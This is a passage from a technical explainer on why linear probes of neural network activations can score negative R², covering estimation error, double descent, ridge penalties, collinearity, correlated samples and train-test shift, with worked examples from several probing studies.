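With fewer dimensions, the fit is no longer exact, but it still fits some of the noise. If the target is unrelated to the activations, least squares with an intercept explains on average a fraction d/(n − 1) of the target's variance in the training data. With 768 dimensions and 1,000 examples, the average training R² is 0.77.

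A small example shows how fitting noise leads to error. Suppose the target is pure noise, and two training examples with activations (1, 0) and (1, 0.1) have targets 1 and −1. Fitting the first example exactly requires a first weight of 1. Fitting the second then requires 1 + 0.1w₂ = −1, so the second weight is −20. A new example with activations (0, 1) gets a prediction of −20, far outside the range of the training targets. The second weight is so large because the training examples differ by only 0.1 in their second activation but by 2 in their targets.

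### The expected error on new examples

The average size of this error has an exact formula when the activations are independent and normal with mean zero and variance 1, and the target is a weighted sum of them plus independent normal noise with variance σ². Even the true weights would leave an expected squared error of σ² on a new example. Estimated weights increase it by their squared distance from the true weights.

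If d is below n − 1, the expected extra error is

σ² · d/(n − d − 1)

If d exceeds n + 1, infinitely many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly. The usual choice is the one with the smallest sum of squares, which is also where gradient descent ends up if it starts from zero. Its expected extra error is

σ² · n/(d − n − 1) + s² · (1 − n/d)

where s² is the variance of the weighted sum, that is, of the signal. For d from n − 1 to n + 1 the expectation is infinite. Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, proved the result for d above n and credit the other case to Breiman and Freedman, who published it in 1983.

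The first formula follows from the error in each weight. Each weight is estimated from the part of its activation that the other d − 1 activations cannot reproduce. Across the training examples, the sum of squares of this leftover part follows a chi-squared distribution with n − d + 1 degrees of freedom, and the variance of the weight's error is σ² divided by that sum. The reciprocal of the sum averages 1/(n − d − 1), so the variances for all d weights add up to σ²d/(n − d − 1) on average.

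When d exceeds n, Belkin and colleagues use the same argument with the roles of examples and dimensions swapped. The argument now depends on the part of each example's activation vector that lies outside the span of the other n − 1 vectors. The squared length of this part has d − n + 1 degrees of freedom, and summing over the n examples gives n/(d − n − 1). The term with s² arises because the smallest-weight solution is a combination of the n training vectors, which span only n of the d directions. On average, the probe therefore misses a fraction 1 − n/d of the signal's variance.

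(The formulas assume centred data and no intercept. Fitting an intercept uses up one example. With the training mean as the baseline, one only has to replace n with n − 1 in both formulas.)

#### A target with no signal

If the activations carry no information about the target, all of the target's variance is noise, and the expected R² is minus the extra error divided by σ². With 1,000 training examples, the expected R² is −100/899 = −0.11 at d = 100 and −768/231 = −3.32 at d = 768. It has no finite value at d = 1,000. At d = 4,096, a common width for a language model, it is −1,000/3,095 = −0.32.

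If a probe's predictions are uncorrelated with the true values but have the same mean, its R² is minus the variance of the predictions divided by the variance of the true values. With 768 activation dimensions, the predictions' standard deviation is 1.8 times that of the true values, so R² is about −3. With 4,096 dimensions, the ratio is only 0.57 and R² is about −0.3, although the predictions are just as uninformative.

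The same formulas give the expected score when there is a signal. As before, q is the share of the target's variance that the best possible weights would explain. The table shows the expected R² for 1,000 training examples.

| Dimensions (d) | No signal (q = 0) | Half readable (q = 0.5) | Mostly readable (q = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.11 | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| 768 | −3.32 | −1.16 | 0.57 |
| 990 | −110 | −54.5 | −10.1 |
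| 1,000 | no finite value | no finite value | no finite value |
| 4,096 | −0.32 | −0.04 | 0.19 |

A more negative R² does not necessarily mean that the activations contain less information about the target. A target that is half readable from 768 dimensions scores −1.16, lower than the −0.11 for a target that is completely absent from 100 dimensions. The predictions in the first case still have a correlation of about 0.34 with the true values.

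When d is less than n, the extra error is proportional to the noise, so it is much smaller for a target that the activations determine almost exactly than for a noisy one. This may be why only some of Vakalis's quantities had strongly negative scores, although all of the probes used the same 768 dimensions.

#### How far the formulas apply to real activations

Real activation dimensions are not independent, and their variances differ. But when d is below n, the extra error does not depend on the covariance of the features, as Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) show in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*. They show that the limiting curve for normal features also holds for features from a one-layer neural network with random weights and a purely nonlinear activation function.

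When d is above n, the covariance does matter. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* predicted detection rates for 500 concepts using five-fold probes, each trained on 400 examples in 5,376 dimensions. If those dimensions had been independent and equally variable, the expected R² could not have exceeded 400/5,376, or 0.07, for any ridge penalty, because ridge weights are combinations of the training vectors. The study obtained 0.444. Hastie and colleagues explain that results change qualitatively when the signal lies along the directions in which the features vary most. The table's figures for d = 4,096 are therefore a poor guide to a network whose activations vary mainly in a few informative directions.

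### How strong a signal must be to score above zero

For d below n − 1, the expected squared error is (1 − q)(n − 1)/(n − d − 1) times the variance of the target. R² is positive when this factor is less than 1, which means that

q > d/(n − 1)

With 768 dimensions and 1,000 examples, the fitted probe can be expected to beat a constant only if the best possible linear R² exceeds 0.77, which is also the training R² that a probe fitted to pure noise would get. This condition uses the ratio of expected errors, as in the definition by Hawinkel and colleagues. Averaging R² over small test folds would lower the score further.

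Solving for n shows that the probe needs just over d/q training examples. A target that is half readable from 4,096 dimensions needs more than about 8,200 examples, and one that is 10% readable needs about 41,000. Many probing datasets are smaller than that, and probes trained on them without a penalty would get negative scores even when the information is present.

When d is above n + 1, the condition for a positive expected R² becomes q > d/(2d − n − 1). This threshold is 0.57 at d = 4,096 and n = 1,000, and it never falls below one half. Even for a target with no noise, the expected R² is only n/d, or 0.24 here, because the training examples span only n of the d directions. When all dimensions vary equally, adding more of them can therefore bring a negative R² closer to zero without making the probe useful.

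### The peak where n equals d

As d increases with n fixed, the test error of unpenalised regression often falls at first, then climbs steeply to a peak near d = n and falls again. Researchers call this shape double descent. According to *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020), experiments with smallest-weight linear fits had shown it in learning curves, which plot error against n, before the name existed.

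*More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (Nakkiran, 2019) examines how test error changes with the number of training examples, n. With 1,000 dimensions, a signal variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.01, test error first falls as n increases, then rises to a peak at n = 1,000, and falls from then on. The expected R² calculated from the formulas is 0.80 with 900 examples, −0.11 with 990 and 0.89 with 1,100. A probe can therefore get a negative score even when 99% of the target's variance is linearly predictable, and in this setting increasing the training set from 900 to 990 examples makes the probe much worse.

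When n = d, exactly one set of weights fits the training data, and it also fits the noise. Nakkiran explains why this is a problem by adding one example to d − 1 existing ones. Nearly all of the new activation vector lies in directions that the earlier examples already cover, and only a small component points in the one remaining direction. The weight along that direction is the part of the new target that the earlier examples leave unexplained, divided by this small component, which makes the weight very large. The weight of −20 in the two-example case arose the same way.

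More dimensions allow a perfect fit with smaller weights. If the two examples in that case had a third activation, with values 0 and 1, the smallest-weight solution would be about (1, −0.2, −2). The fit would still be perfect, but the largest weight would have a magnitude of 2 instead of 20. Hastie and colleagues explain more generally that extra features let the fit be spread over more, smaller weights. They also find that a well-chosen ridge penalty always does at least as well as no penalty in this model, and that it removes the peak.

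Cross-validation can accidentally put a probe near the peak, because n counts only the examples in the training folds. With 960 examples and 768 dimensions, five-fold cross-validation trains on 768 examples, exactly at the peak. For a target with no signal, the expected score with pooled errors is about −1.7 with two folds and −8.1 with ten, and it has no finite value with five.

### Scores at several training-set sizes

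A single negative R² can result from too little data or from an absent signal. Plotting R² against the number of training examples, n, often shows which is the cause. The next table gives the expected R² for 768 dimensions.

| Training examples (n) | No signal (q = 0) | Weak signal (q = 0.05) | Half readable (q = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | −0.35 | −0.32 | −0.05 |
| 600 | −3.59 | −3.37 | −1.41 |
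| 1,000 | −3.32 | −3.11 | −1.16 |
| 2,000 | −0.62 | −0.54 | 0.19 |
| 5,000 | −0.18 | −0.12 | 0.41 |
| 20,000 | −0.04 | 0.01 | 0.48 |

All three curves rise once n is well past d, so a rising curve is not by itself evidence of a signal. Without a signal, the score approaches zero from below but never crosses it, while with a signal it crosses zero near n = d/q and levels off at q. The score for a half-readable target crosses zero at about 1,500 examples. For a weak signal, this happens only at about 15,400 examples, and until then the curve looks almost the same as one with no signal. To the left of the peak, more data lowers the score in every column, so a curve that stops at 600 examples would be badly misleading.

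One can also estimate q from each point on the right-hand side of the peak by rearranging the expected error:

q = 1 − (1 − R²)(n − d − 1)/(n − 1)

A score of −1.16 at n = 1,000 gives q = 0.50, and so does a score of 0.41 at n = 5,000. If scores at several training sizes agree on q, estimation error accounts for the low ones. If they disagree by more than chance, something else is wrong, such as dependence among the examples. (The formula applies only to probes without a penalty, and near the peak a single score is too erratic to be worth converting. Whether a small estimate of q differs from zero is a separate question, which requires comparison with targets known to carry no signal.)

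Several recent probing studies report curves of this kind, though for classifiers rather than regressions. The largest study, *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026), trained probes on 20 language models with between 32 and a million labelled examples. One task was to tell true statements from false ones. The error measure was 0.5 for guessing and 0 for a perfect probe. With few labels, the probes for every Qwen2.5 model had an error near 0.5, and with many labels the error for each model levelled off at its own floor. The smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) needed 8,200 labels to get halfway to its floor, while the largest (72 billion) needed 240.

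On the fitted curve, a probe of the smallest model has an error of about 0.46 with 1,000 labels and 0.18 with a million, so the high error at 1,000 labels reflects too little data rather than an absent signal. With too little data, a classifier scored by error ends up near chance, whereas an unpenalised regression on the same activations could have an R² of −3. Larger models needed far fewer labels, even though they generally have wider activations, so d alone is a poor guide to how many labels a probe needs.

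Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, used a learning curve to check whether a failed probe could have succeeded. A language model, Gemma-4-31B, chose between two routes through a small graph described in text. The probe had to predict, from the model's 5,376-dimensional activations, which of two continuations of the rejected route led to a reward. Its accuracy in the first round was 47.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. A positive control, which involved identifying an easily available label on the chosen route from twelve candidates, also did poorly. Its accuracy was 40% at the layer first chosen and 75% at a better layer that Sion found afterwards, below the 80% required in advance. At the better layer, accuracy was still rising with more training data.

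Sion therefore treated the first result as inconclusive and collected more data. In the second round the control reached 0.886, while accuracy on the rejected route was 0.521, still indistinguishable from guessing. This makes a general shortage of data a much less likely explanation. There could still be a signal too weak to detect with that many examples, since the control may have been an easier target, and Sion records the outcome as not detected rather than absent.

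A shorter check is to compare two training-set sizes. *Inside-Out* (2025), a study of facts that language models encode but do not express, found that a probe trained on 1,000 questions did nearly as well as one trained on 2,000, and concluded that its probe was not under-trained. Such a comparison is reasonable evidence of sufficient training data when the probe already performs well, but much weaker evidence when its score is stuck near zero. In the weak-signal column above, quadrupling n only raises the score from −0.12 to 0.01.

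### Counting independent examples

In all of these formulas, n is the number of independent examples, which is often much smaller than the number of rows in a probing dataset. Suppose a researcher probes for publication dates using 200 tokens from each of 50 documents. The dataset has 10,000 rows but only 50 dates. If the rows were independent, the break-even condition with 4,096 dimensions would require a q of only 0.41. However, whatever part of a date the activations cannot explain is the same for every token in the document, so it does not average out over the 200 rows. In the extreme case where all of a document's tokens have the same activations, the dataset holds 50 distinct examples, and even a noise-free target has an expected R² of about 0.01 if the dimensions vary equally. Real tokens differ from one another, so real datasets fall between this case and that of 10,000 independent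 examples. Gurnee and Tegmark avoided this problem by saving activations at only one token per place name.

Correcting for correlated training examples takes more than using a smaller n. In *Risk and cross validation in ridge regression with correlated samples*, Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024) derived the expected error for such data. They found that formulas that assume independence fail even under relatively mild correlation, as does generalized cross-validation, which estimates test error by rescaling training error. In their simulations of strongly correlated data, earlier corrections to generalized cross-validation gave error estimates that were too low or too high. They also show that test points correlated with the training data make a model look better than it will be on truly new data.

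Robot studies face this problem because successive video frames are nearly alike. *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* fits its probes by unpenalized least squares and holds out whole episodes instead of single frames, which keeps near-copies of the test frames out of the training set. Most of its tasks under altered conditions have 30 to 50 scenes, but a few have ten or fewer, including four tasks with only four scenes each. A low score on these smaller tasks could come partly from badly estimated weights rather than lost information, however many frames the scenes supply. Vakalis's comparison of two network designs likewise uses 1,552 recorded states from only 16 episodes.

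Sion built groups of related graphs, kept each group on one side of the split and based the significance test on group averages. The final score for the rejected route is therefore based on 141 independent groups. The horizontal axis of a learning curve should also count independent groups. If a researcher enlarges the training set by taking more tokens from the same 50 documents, the curve can level off because no new documents are being added. This plateau looks the same as one caused by the limit of what the activations contain.

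## Correlated activation dimensions and the ridge penalty

Activation dimensions tend to be correlated, so the values of some help predict the values of others. Strong linear dependence of this kind is called collinearity. It makes the weights of an unpenalised probe unreliable, but it does not lower the expected score, and so does not explain negative scores, when there are more training examples than dimensions and the test data resemble the training data. Collinearity matters in other circumstances, and it also determines how much a ridge penalty can help.

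### Measuring collinearity

The covariance matrix of the activations shows how much each dimension varies and how closely each pair varies together. Its eigenvectors, the principal directions, are d perpendicular directions along which the activations are uncorrelated. Each eigenvalue λ is the variance along its direction, and α denotes the ridge penalty. Activations are collinear when some eigenvalues are tiny compared with the largest. An eigenvalue of zero means that at least one dimension is an exact weighted sum of the others, plus a constant.

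If two activations each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.99, their covariance matrix has eigenvalues of 1.99 for the direction in which they rise together and 0.01 for the direction in which they move apart. Probes with weights (1, 1) and (3, −1) give nearly the same predictions because the two activations are nearly equal. The predictions typically differ by about 0.28, while each probe's predictions have a standard deviation of about 2. With noisy targets, the two probes are hard to distinguish using a training set.

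The variance inflation factor measures how much correlation with the other activations increases the variance of a single weight. It equals 1/(1 − R²ⱼ), where R²ⱼ is the score for predicting activation j from all the others. At a correlation of 0.99 it is 1/(1 − 0.9801), or about 50, so the weight's standard error is about seven times what it would be without the correlation. Along a principal direction with eigenvalue λ, the estimated weight has variance σ²/(nλ), where σ² is the variance of the noise in the target and n is the number of examples. *Maximum Likelihood Ridge Regression* (2022) notes that directions with small eigenvalues necessarily have unstable weights.

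### Unstable weights and stable predictions

The effect of a wrong weight on a prediction depends on how much the activations vary along its direction. If the test data resemble the training data, activations along a direction with variance λ have a weight with variance σ²/(nλ). The product of the two variances is the direction's contribution to the expected squared prediction error, and it equals σ²/n whatever the value of λ. When activations barely vary along a direction, its weight is very uncertain, but the error in that weight is multiplied by very small numbers.

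An exact argument also shows that collinearity doesn't hurt least-squares predictions when n exceeds d and no dimension is redundant. Replacing every activation vector a with Ma, where M is any invertible matrix, leaves the set of possible predictors unchanged, because any weighted sum of the old features is also a weighted sum of the new ones, and vice versa. Only one of these predictors has the smallest training error, and least squares picks it in both cases, so the predictions and the held-out R² stay the same. One possible M makes all the dimensions uncorrelated with equal variance, so removing the collinearity wouldn't change the predictions.

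*Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) states that least squares becomes unstable when predictors are highly correlated or when the number of predictors is close to the number of examples. Both conditions destabilise the weights, but on matched data only the second raises the expected prediction error.

In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) probed Llama-2-7B for people's birth years, using 8,000 names and 4,096 activation dimensions. The activations were extremely collinear, with a variance of 25,570 along the top principal direction and about 0.02 along the direction of the unpenalised probe's weights. Trained on 80% of the names, that probe had a squared error of 0.05 times the target's variance on the training data and 0.38 times on the rest.

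The earlier formulas in n and d contain no eigenvalues. For a held-out error of 0.38, they give an error of 0.137 for the best possible linear probe, and training errors of 0.049 for this fit and 0.067 for a fit to all 8,000 names. Emneby and colleagues measured training errors of 0.05 and 0.067. So the large gap between training and test error is what one would expect from 4,096 dimensions and 6,400 examples, with or without collinearity.

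Their other test case was a small transformer with 64-dimensional activations, trained on sequences from a simple random process. When they fitted an unpenalised probe to every possible sequence of up to eight symbols, 91.5% of its squared weight lay on one direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸. But when they held out some of the sequences, the unpenalised probe's test error was 0.00043, about a tenth of the ridge probe's.

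### When collinearity does lower the score

Small movements no longer offset large weights if the test activations move further along a direction than the training activations did. Suppose that the two activations with a correlation of 0.99 are uncorrelated in the test data, and that the target is pure noise. With 100 training examples, the expected extra error rises from 2σ²/97 to 100.5σ²/97, and the expected R² falls from −0.02 to −1.04. The 100.5 is the sum of the two variance inflation factors, which here measure how much the extra error grows when the correlation disappears.

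A change in how the activations are stored can have the same effect. If a probe has a weight of 1,000 on a direction with a standard deviation of 0.001, that direction contributes about 1 to a typical prediction. Saving the test activations at lower precision, with rounding errors of 0.01 along that direction, would shift the predictions by about 10.

Rounding can also make the fit itself inaccurate. Many programs solve least squares through the covariance matrix, which can lose about as many decimal digits as there are zeros in the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest. In the Llama-2-7B data this ratio is above a million, so the fit can lose about six or more of the roughly seven digits that 32-bit numbers hold. The small transformer's ratio is too large even for 64-bit numbers, which hold about sixteen digits. Layer normalization, the step that produced those activations, may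 be responsible, because it subtracts each vector's mean and so forces one weighted sum of the dimensions to be constant apart from rounding. Computing the fit in 64 bits from the singular value decomposition of the activation matrix itself loses only about half as many digits.

The invariance argument no longer applies when there are more dimensions than examples. The smallest-weight solution then depends on the units, because an activation multiplied by ten needs only a tenth of the weight to contribute the same amount to the prediction. The fit therefore relies mostly on high-variance directions, which helps only if those directions predict the target.

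### How ridge treats each direction

In terms of α, the ridge penalty is nα(w₁² + … + w_d²). According to *Mathematics of Data Science*, Hoerl and Kennard chose the name "ridge" in 1970 for the long, flat trough that collinearity creates in the squared error as a function of the weights. Many weights along this trough fit almost equally well, and the penalty favours the smaller ones.

The problem splits into one small regression for each principal direction. If c is the covariance between the target and the activations along a direction, least squares gives the weight c/λ and ridge gives c/(λ + α). Ridge therefore multiplies the least-squares weight by

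λ/(λ + α)

With the two correlated activations and α = 0.1, this factor is 0.95 for the direction with variance 1.99 and 0.09 for the direction with variance 0.01, so the ridge penalty shrinks the weight along the first direction only slightly and the weight along the second almost to zero.

The sum of these factors over all directions is the effective number of dimensions. It equals d without a penalty and approaches zero as α grows. *A semi-automatic method to guide the choice of ridge parameter* (2012) compares several definitions, one of which sums the squared factors instead. That sum divided by n is roughly the extra error from noise, as a share of σ².

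The table applies this to a probe with 768 dimensions and 1,000 training examples. Fifty directions have variance 1 and the other 718 have variance 0.001. In the last two columns, half of the target's variance can be predicted from a single direction. The scores with a penalty are approximations from the large-sample formula for ridge regression with normally distributed activations.

| Penalty (α) | Effective dimensions | R², no signal | R², signal in a high-variance direction | R², signal in a low-variance direction |
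|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 768 | −3.32 | −1.16 | −1.16 |
| 0.0001 | 703 | −1.00 | 0.00 | −0.04 |
| 0.001 | 409 | −0.20 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| 0.01 | 115 | −0.06 | 0.47 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 53 | −0.04 | 0.47 | −0.03 |
| 1 | 26 | −0.01 | 0.36 | −0.01 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

In this example, collinearity makes the penalty so useful. A penalty of 0.01 nearly removes 718 noisy directions and barely shrinks the other 50. If all the directions varied equally, ridge would shrink signal and noise by the same factor.

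The last column shows the cost. The probe can find a signal in a low-variance direction only if the penalty is close to 0.001, and even then it scores 0.19 out of a possible 0.5. At α = 0.1 the score is −0.03, which one could easily take for a target that the network does not represent. (If the low-variance direction determined the target exactly, an unpenalised probe would recover it perfectly from the same 1,000 examples.)

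The ridge penalty may have reduced the accuracy of the Llama-2-7B probes in the same way. The ridge probe's squared error was 0.27 in training and 0.28 on held-out names, so it hardly overfitted. But the best possible linear probe would have an error of about 0.14 according to the formulas, which suggests that roughly half of the ridge probe's error came from the penalty. Emneby and colleagues chose this penalty for its effect when they altered the network's activations, and a probe with a weaker penalty would probably have predicted better.

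#### Keeping only the top principal components

Another common approach is to fit an unpenalised probe to the few principal directions with the most variance and discard the rest. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) describes this as effectively giving the discarded directions zero weight, and contrasts this discrete cut-off with ridge's continuous shrinkage. In the example above, keeping the top fifty directions gives an expected R² of 0.47 when the signal is in a high-variance direction and −0.05 when it is in a low-variance one, close to the values for ridge with α = 0.1.

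A direction's variance does not show whether it matters for a given target. In Llama-2-7B, the ridge probe for birth years largely ignored the top principal direction, whose variance was about 6,700 times that of the direction the probe used. *Double Descent* (2024) cites an argument for dropping directions with small eigenvalues because they are unreliable. The weights fitted along those directions are unreliable, but a probe restricted to the top components cannot detect any signal in the directions it drops. When such a probe fails, ridge with a weak enough penalty can still reveal that signal.

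### Choosing the penalty

The best penalty depends on the target, as the table shows, so researchers usually try a grid of values and keep the one with the smallest error on held-out data. A wide grid adds little computation, because a single singular value decomposition of the activations gives the ridge solution for every penalty (*Ridge Regularization*, 2020).

The ridge penalty must be selected without using the test data. *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations* (2026) selects it by five-fold cross-validation, then refits the scaling and the probe on the whole training portion and scores the refitted probe once on the test set.

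In scikit-learn, *alpha* is the total penalty, which is nα in the notation used here. An *alpha* of 1,000 therefore corresponds to α = 1 with 1,000 examples but only α = 0.01 with 100,000, so a grid that is wide enough for a small dataset may not include strong enough penalties for a larger one.

Ridge also depends on the scale of each activation dimension, but rotating the activations makes no difference. Many researchers therefore standardise each dimension to variance 1. This does not remove the correlations, and it can magnify a dimension that contains little except rounding error. Tello Ayala, Perlis and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views*, avoid this magnification by never dividing by less than 1% of the largest standard deviation.

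Vakalis adopted both measures after the pilot with TD-MPC2's 768-dimensional state gave strongly negative scores. The final protocol standardises the features, chooses the penalty by grid search on a separate part of the data, and reports R² for each quantity. Vakalis describes the pilot as a case of confusing a probe's capacity with the information in the network. Estimation error seems the most likely cause of the negative scores. The later comparison of two networks used 1,552 states, split equally between training and testing. If the pilot used the same number and split, it had 776 training examples for 768 dimensions, almost exactly at the peak of the error curve. Collinearity alone would not have produced such scores, unless the test episodes varied along directions that barely varied in the training episodes.

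### Ordinary and ridge probes on molecules

In *Molecules Meet Language*, Elabid, Brzoza and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of probe on a network that compresses a molecule, written as a string of symbols, into 256 numbers. The probes predicted 14 chemical descriptors, such as the number of heavy atoms. In a second version, the researchers first subtracted whatever four simple statistics of the string, such as its length, could predict.

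| Target | Ordinary probe, mean R² | Ridge probe, mean R² |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptor | 0.707 | 0.741 |
| Descriptor minus the part predictable from the string | 0.564 | 0.625 |

Ridge scored higher on every descriptor in both versions. Elabid and colleagues still kept the ordinary probe for their main analysis because they also used its weights as a steering direction, and they argue that a penalty may shrink or rotate that direction. To steer, they moved a molecule's 256 numbers along the direction, decoded the result and checked whether the property had changed.

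Experiments by Emneby and colleagues suggest the opposite. They took the activations for one person's name and replaced the component along the probe's direction with the value from another person's name. With the unpenalised direction, the model's predicted decade of birth was as far from the second person's as with no replacement (a squared error of 13.7), but with the ridge direction the error fell to 7.1. However, they had only about two examples per dimension, while the molecular study had about 2,500. In that study, Elabid and colleagues found that the unpenalised directions barely changed when refitted to resampled data, and used them to steer several properties successfully.

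The size of the ridge advantage is puzzling for the same reason. With 635,522 training molecules and 256 dimensions, estimation error should lower an ordinary probe's R² by at most about 0.0004, which is too little for shrinkage to explain a gain of 0.034. In another of the study's networks, also with 256 dimensions, the R² scores of the two kinds of probe are within 0.005 of each other on every descriptor reported for both. The 0.034 gap may come from another difference between the two analyses or from a numerical problem in the ordinary fit, so it is weak evidence that a penalty helps.

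### A tuned ridge probe far below zero

As the ridge penalty grows, all the weights shrink towards zero and the prediction for every example approaches the training mean. On a large test set from the same population, predicting the training mean gives an R² just below zero. A search over a wide enough grid will select a large penalty if no smaller one does better, so a well-tuned ridge probe should rarely score far below zero on such data, even when the activations contain no information about the target.

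The probe results in Tello Ayala and colleagues support this. They trained networks on synthetic images with known underlying factors and probed for each factor, using 4,096 training and 4,096 test examples. Their penalties scaled with n, and the training mean was one of the candidate predictors. Many probes failed, partly because some networks were built to remove a factor, but the lowest of 450 linear scores was −0.016. They also fitted probes to the products of pairs of dimensions, which turned 64 features into 2,144. The lowest of those 450 scores was −0.131, and the next lowest was −0.022.

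If a tuned ridge probe scores −0.5 on a large test set, researchers should therefore check the procedure, starting with the split, before concluding anything about the network. If the tuning data are random video frames but the test data are whole new episodes, the tuning set will contain near-copies of the training frames. A weak penalty will then look good during tuning, and the probe will fail on the test episodes. If the selected penalty is the largest in the grid, the grid should be extended to include larger penalties. The test features must also be scaled with the means and standard deviations from the training data.

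The size of the score can help identify a coding error. If activations are paired with the wrong targets in the training data, there is no relationship for ridge to fit, and it scores about zero. If they are mispaired only in the test data, a probe that should have scored 0.81 scores about −0.81, because its predictions vary as much as before but no longer correlate with the targets. Forgetting to convert standardised predictions back to the original units can lower the score far more. For birth years with a mean of 1950 and a standard deviation of 25, the predictions would all lie near zero, and R² would be about −6,000.

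## Training and test data that differ

A tuned ridge probe should score near zero or better when the training and test data come from the same population. But researchers often train a probe on some people, scenes, regions or years and test it on others, to find out whether it works on a new group. The training and test data then differ in ways that remain however many examples each group has, whereas the chance differences between small random folds shrink as the folds grow.

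### How a split changes r, k and b

With an unpenalised intercept, a probe's average prediction on the training data equals the average training target. On the test data it becomes

average test prediction = ȳ_train + w₁Δ₁ + … + w_dΔ_d

where Δⱼ is the test average of activation j minus its training average. If the average target is 10 units lower in the new group and the activations change so that the weighted sum is also −10, then the offset b is zero. If the activations change less than that, an offset remains. Activations can also shift for reasons unrelated to the target, such as a different camera or a looser electrode, and the probe is then biased even if the average target is the same in both groups.

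A change in the target's spread affects all three terms. Both k and b are divided by the standard deviation of the test targets, so if that standard deviation halves while the predictions and average error stay the same, k and b double. The correlation r usually falls, because the same errors are larger relative to the differences between the targets.

The relation between activations and target can also change. An activation that rises with drowsiness in one person may stay flat or fall in another. This lowers r, and adding a constant to the predictions or multiplying them by a positive constant can't restore it. A split by subject can change the mean, the spread and the relation at once.

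### Drowsiness in four drivers

*What Masking Geometry Works Best for EEG Foundation Models?* (Guetschel, El Ouahidi and colleagues, 2026) compares 58 networks trained on electroencephalography (EEG), the recording of electrical brain activity through electrodes on the scalp. Each network learned by filling in hidden parts of recordings, and the study varied which parts were hidden. Only one of the twelve datasets used to test the networks, SEED-VIG, has a numerical target. The target measures drowsiness as the share of time, from 0 to 1, that people in a driving simulator had their eyes closed.

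A network produces 69,632 activations for each eight-second window. The researchers reduced these to 5,000 random weighted sums and fitted a ridge probe, choosing from 17 penalties between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁸ the one that scored best on separate validation subjects. The benchmark fixes which subjects are in each part of the data.

| Part | Subjects | Windows | Mean target | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
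| Training | 15 | 13,275 | 0.498 | 0.283 |
| Validation | 2 | 3,540 | 0.433 | 0.269 |
| Test | 4 | 3,540 | 0.385 | 0.175 |

The four test subjects were less drowsy than the training subjects, and their drowsiness varied much less. A predictor that always outputs the training mean has k = 0, so its score is −b². Here b = (0.498 − 0.385)/0.175 = 0.646, which gives an R² of −0.417. Guetschel and colleagues report −0.413, and the small difference comes from rounding in the means and standard deviations. The same constant scores about −0.06 on the validation subjects, so the data used to choose the penalty barely indicate how low the test score will be.

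A ridge probe on the activations of REVE, a published EEG network, had an R² of −0.355 on the test subjects, with a standard deviation of 0.016 over five draws of the random sums. Guetschel and colleagues attribute the negative sign to the train-test split and argue that the informative quantity is the 0.058 gap between the scores of the probe and the constant prediction.

Their comparison is a sensible one, because it amounts to using the training-mean baseline, on which the probe scores 1 − 1.355/1.413 = 0.04. In the units of the target, the root-mean-square error falls from 0.208 to 0.204. The probe did slightly better than the constant on these four people, but the gap does not show how. By the three-term identity,

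gap = k(2r − k) + (0.413 − b²)

The first part is positive only if the predictions rise and fall with the targets. The second is positive whenever the average prediction is closer to the test mean than 0.498 is. If the average prediction stayed at 0.498, a gap of 0.058 would require a correlation of at least 0.24. But a predictor that output 0.490 for every window would score −0.36 and produce nearly the same gap without tracking drowsiness. A shift of 0.008 could mean that the activations correctly indicate that these subjects are slightly less drowsy, or it could come from an unrelated difference between the recordings that happened to lower the predictions.

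Probes can score below the constant, although Guetschel and colleagues call its score a "hard floor" for near-constant predictors. Their 58 configurations scored between −0.848 and −0.082, and CBraMod, another published network, scored −0.716. The lowest-scoring configuration had 31% more squared error than the constant, and the highest-scoring had 23% less. Constant predictions between 0.435 and 0.546 would produce the same range of scores. The actual predictions surely varied from window to window, but the R² scores alone can't show whether a network scored higher because its activations track drowsiness or because its probe's average prediction happened to be closer to the test mean.

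A score below the constant's is no better evidence that information is missing. Suppose that a probe's predictions correlate at 0.3 with the test targets and have an average of 0.498 and a standard deviation of 0.14, half that of the training targets. Then k = 0.8, the first part of the gap is 0.8 × (0.6 − 0.8) = −0.16, and R² is about −0.57. The probe's predictions partly track drowsiness, but they do worse than a constant because they vary too much for people whose drowsiness hardly changes.

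The ambiguity slightly affects the study's main comparison. To average over the twelve datasets, Guetschel and colleagues rescale the scores on each one so that the worst of the 58 configurations gets 0 and the best gets 1. Differences on SEED-VIG therefore count as much as differences on any other dataset.

#### What four subjects can establish

The gap of 0.058 is more than three times the standard deviation of 0.016, but that standard deviation measures only the effect of redrawing the random sums. All five draws used the same four test subjects, so the standard deviation doesn't show how the probe would do on four other drivers. The 3,540 windows add little information about this, since each subject supplies 885 of them in sequence and their drowsiness changes slowly.

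Counting subjects gives a more realistic picture. Even if the probe had beaten the constant on all four subjects, a simple sign test would not have reached the usual 5% threshold, whatever the size of the gap. If the two predictors were equally likely to do better on each subject, the probe would win on all four by chance one time in sixteen.

Subjects in this dataset also differ widely. In the per-subject results of *EEG-FM-Compass* (2026), the root-mean-square error of a linear probe on CBraMod ranges from 0.146 to 0.364 over the first ten subjects, a sixfold difference in squared error. Comparing the probe with a constant prediction on the same subjects removes some of this variation, but probably not enough to make a 4% reduction in squared error reliable.

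In *OmniEEG-Bench*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) split the subjects anew for each of three runs on SEED-VIG, with about a tenth of them in each test set. One of their linear probes has a mean R² of −0.296 and a standard deviation of 0.905 over the runs, more than fifty times the spread that Guetschel and colleagues found by redrawing the random sums. Lu and colleagues conclude that frozen EEG activations generalize poorly to new people when the target is continuous. However, they also report correlations as high as 0.559, so wrong offsets and scales may explain part of the failure.

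### The same error on a narrower range

If a probe's root-mean-square error stays the same, its R² depends only on the spread of the test targets, σ:

R² = 1 − (root-mean-square error)²/σ²

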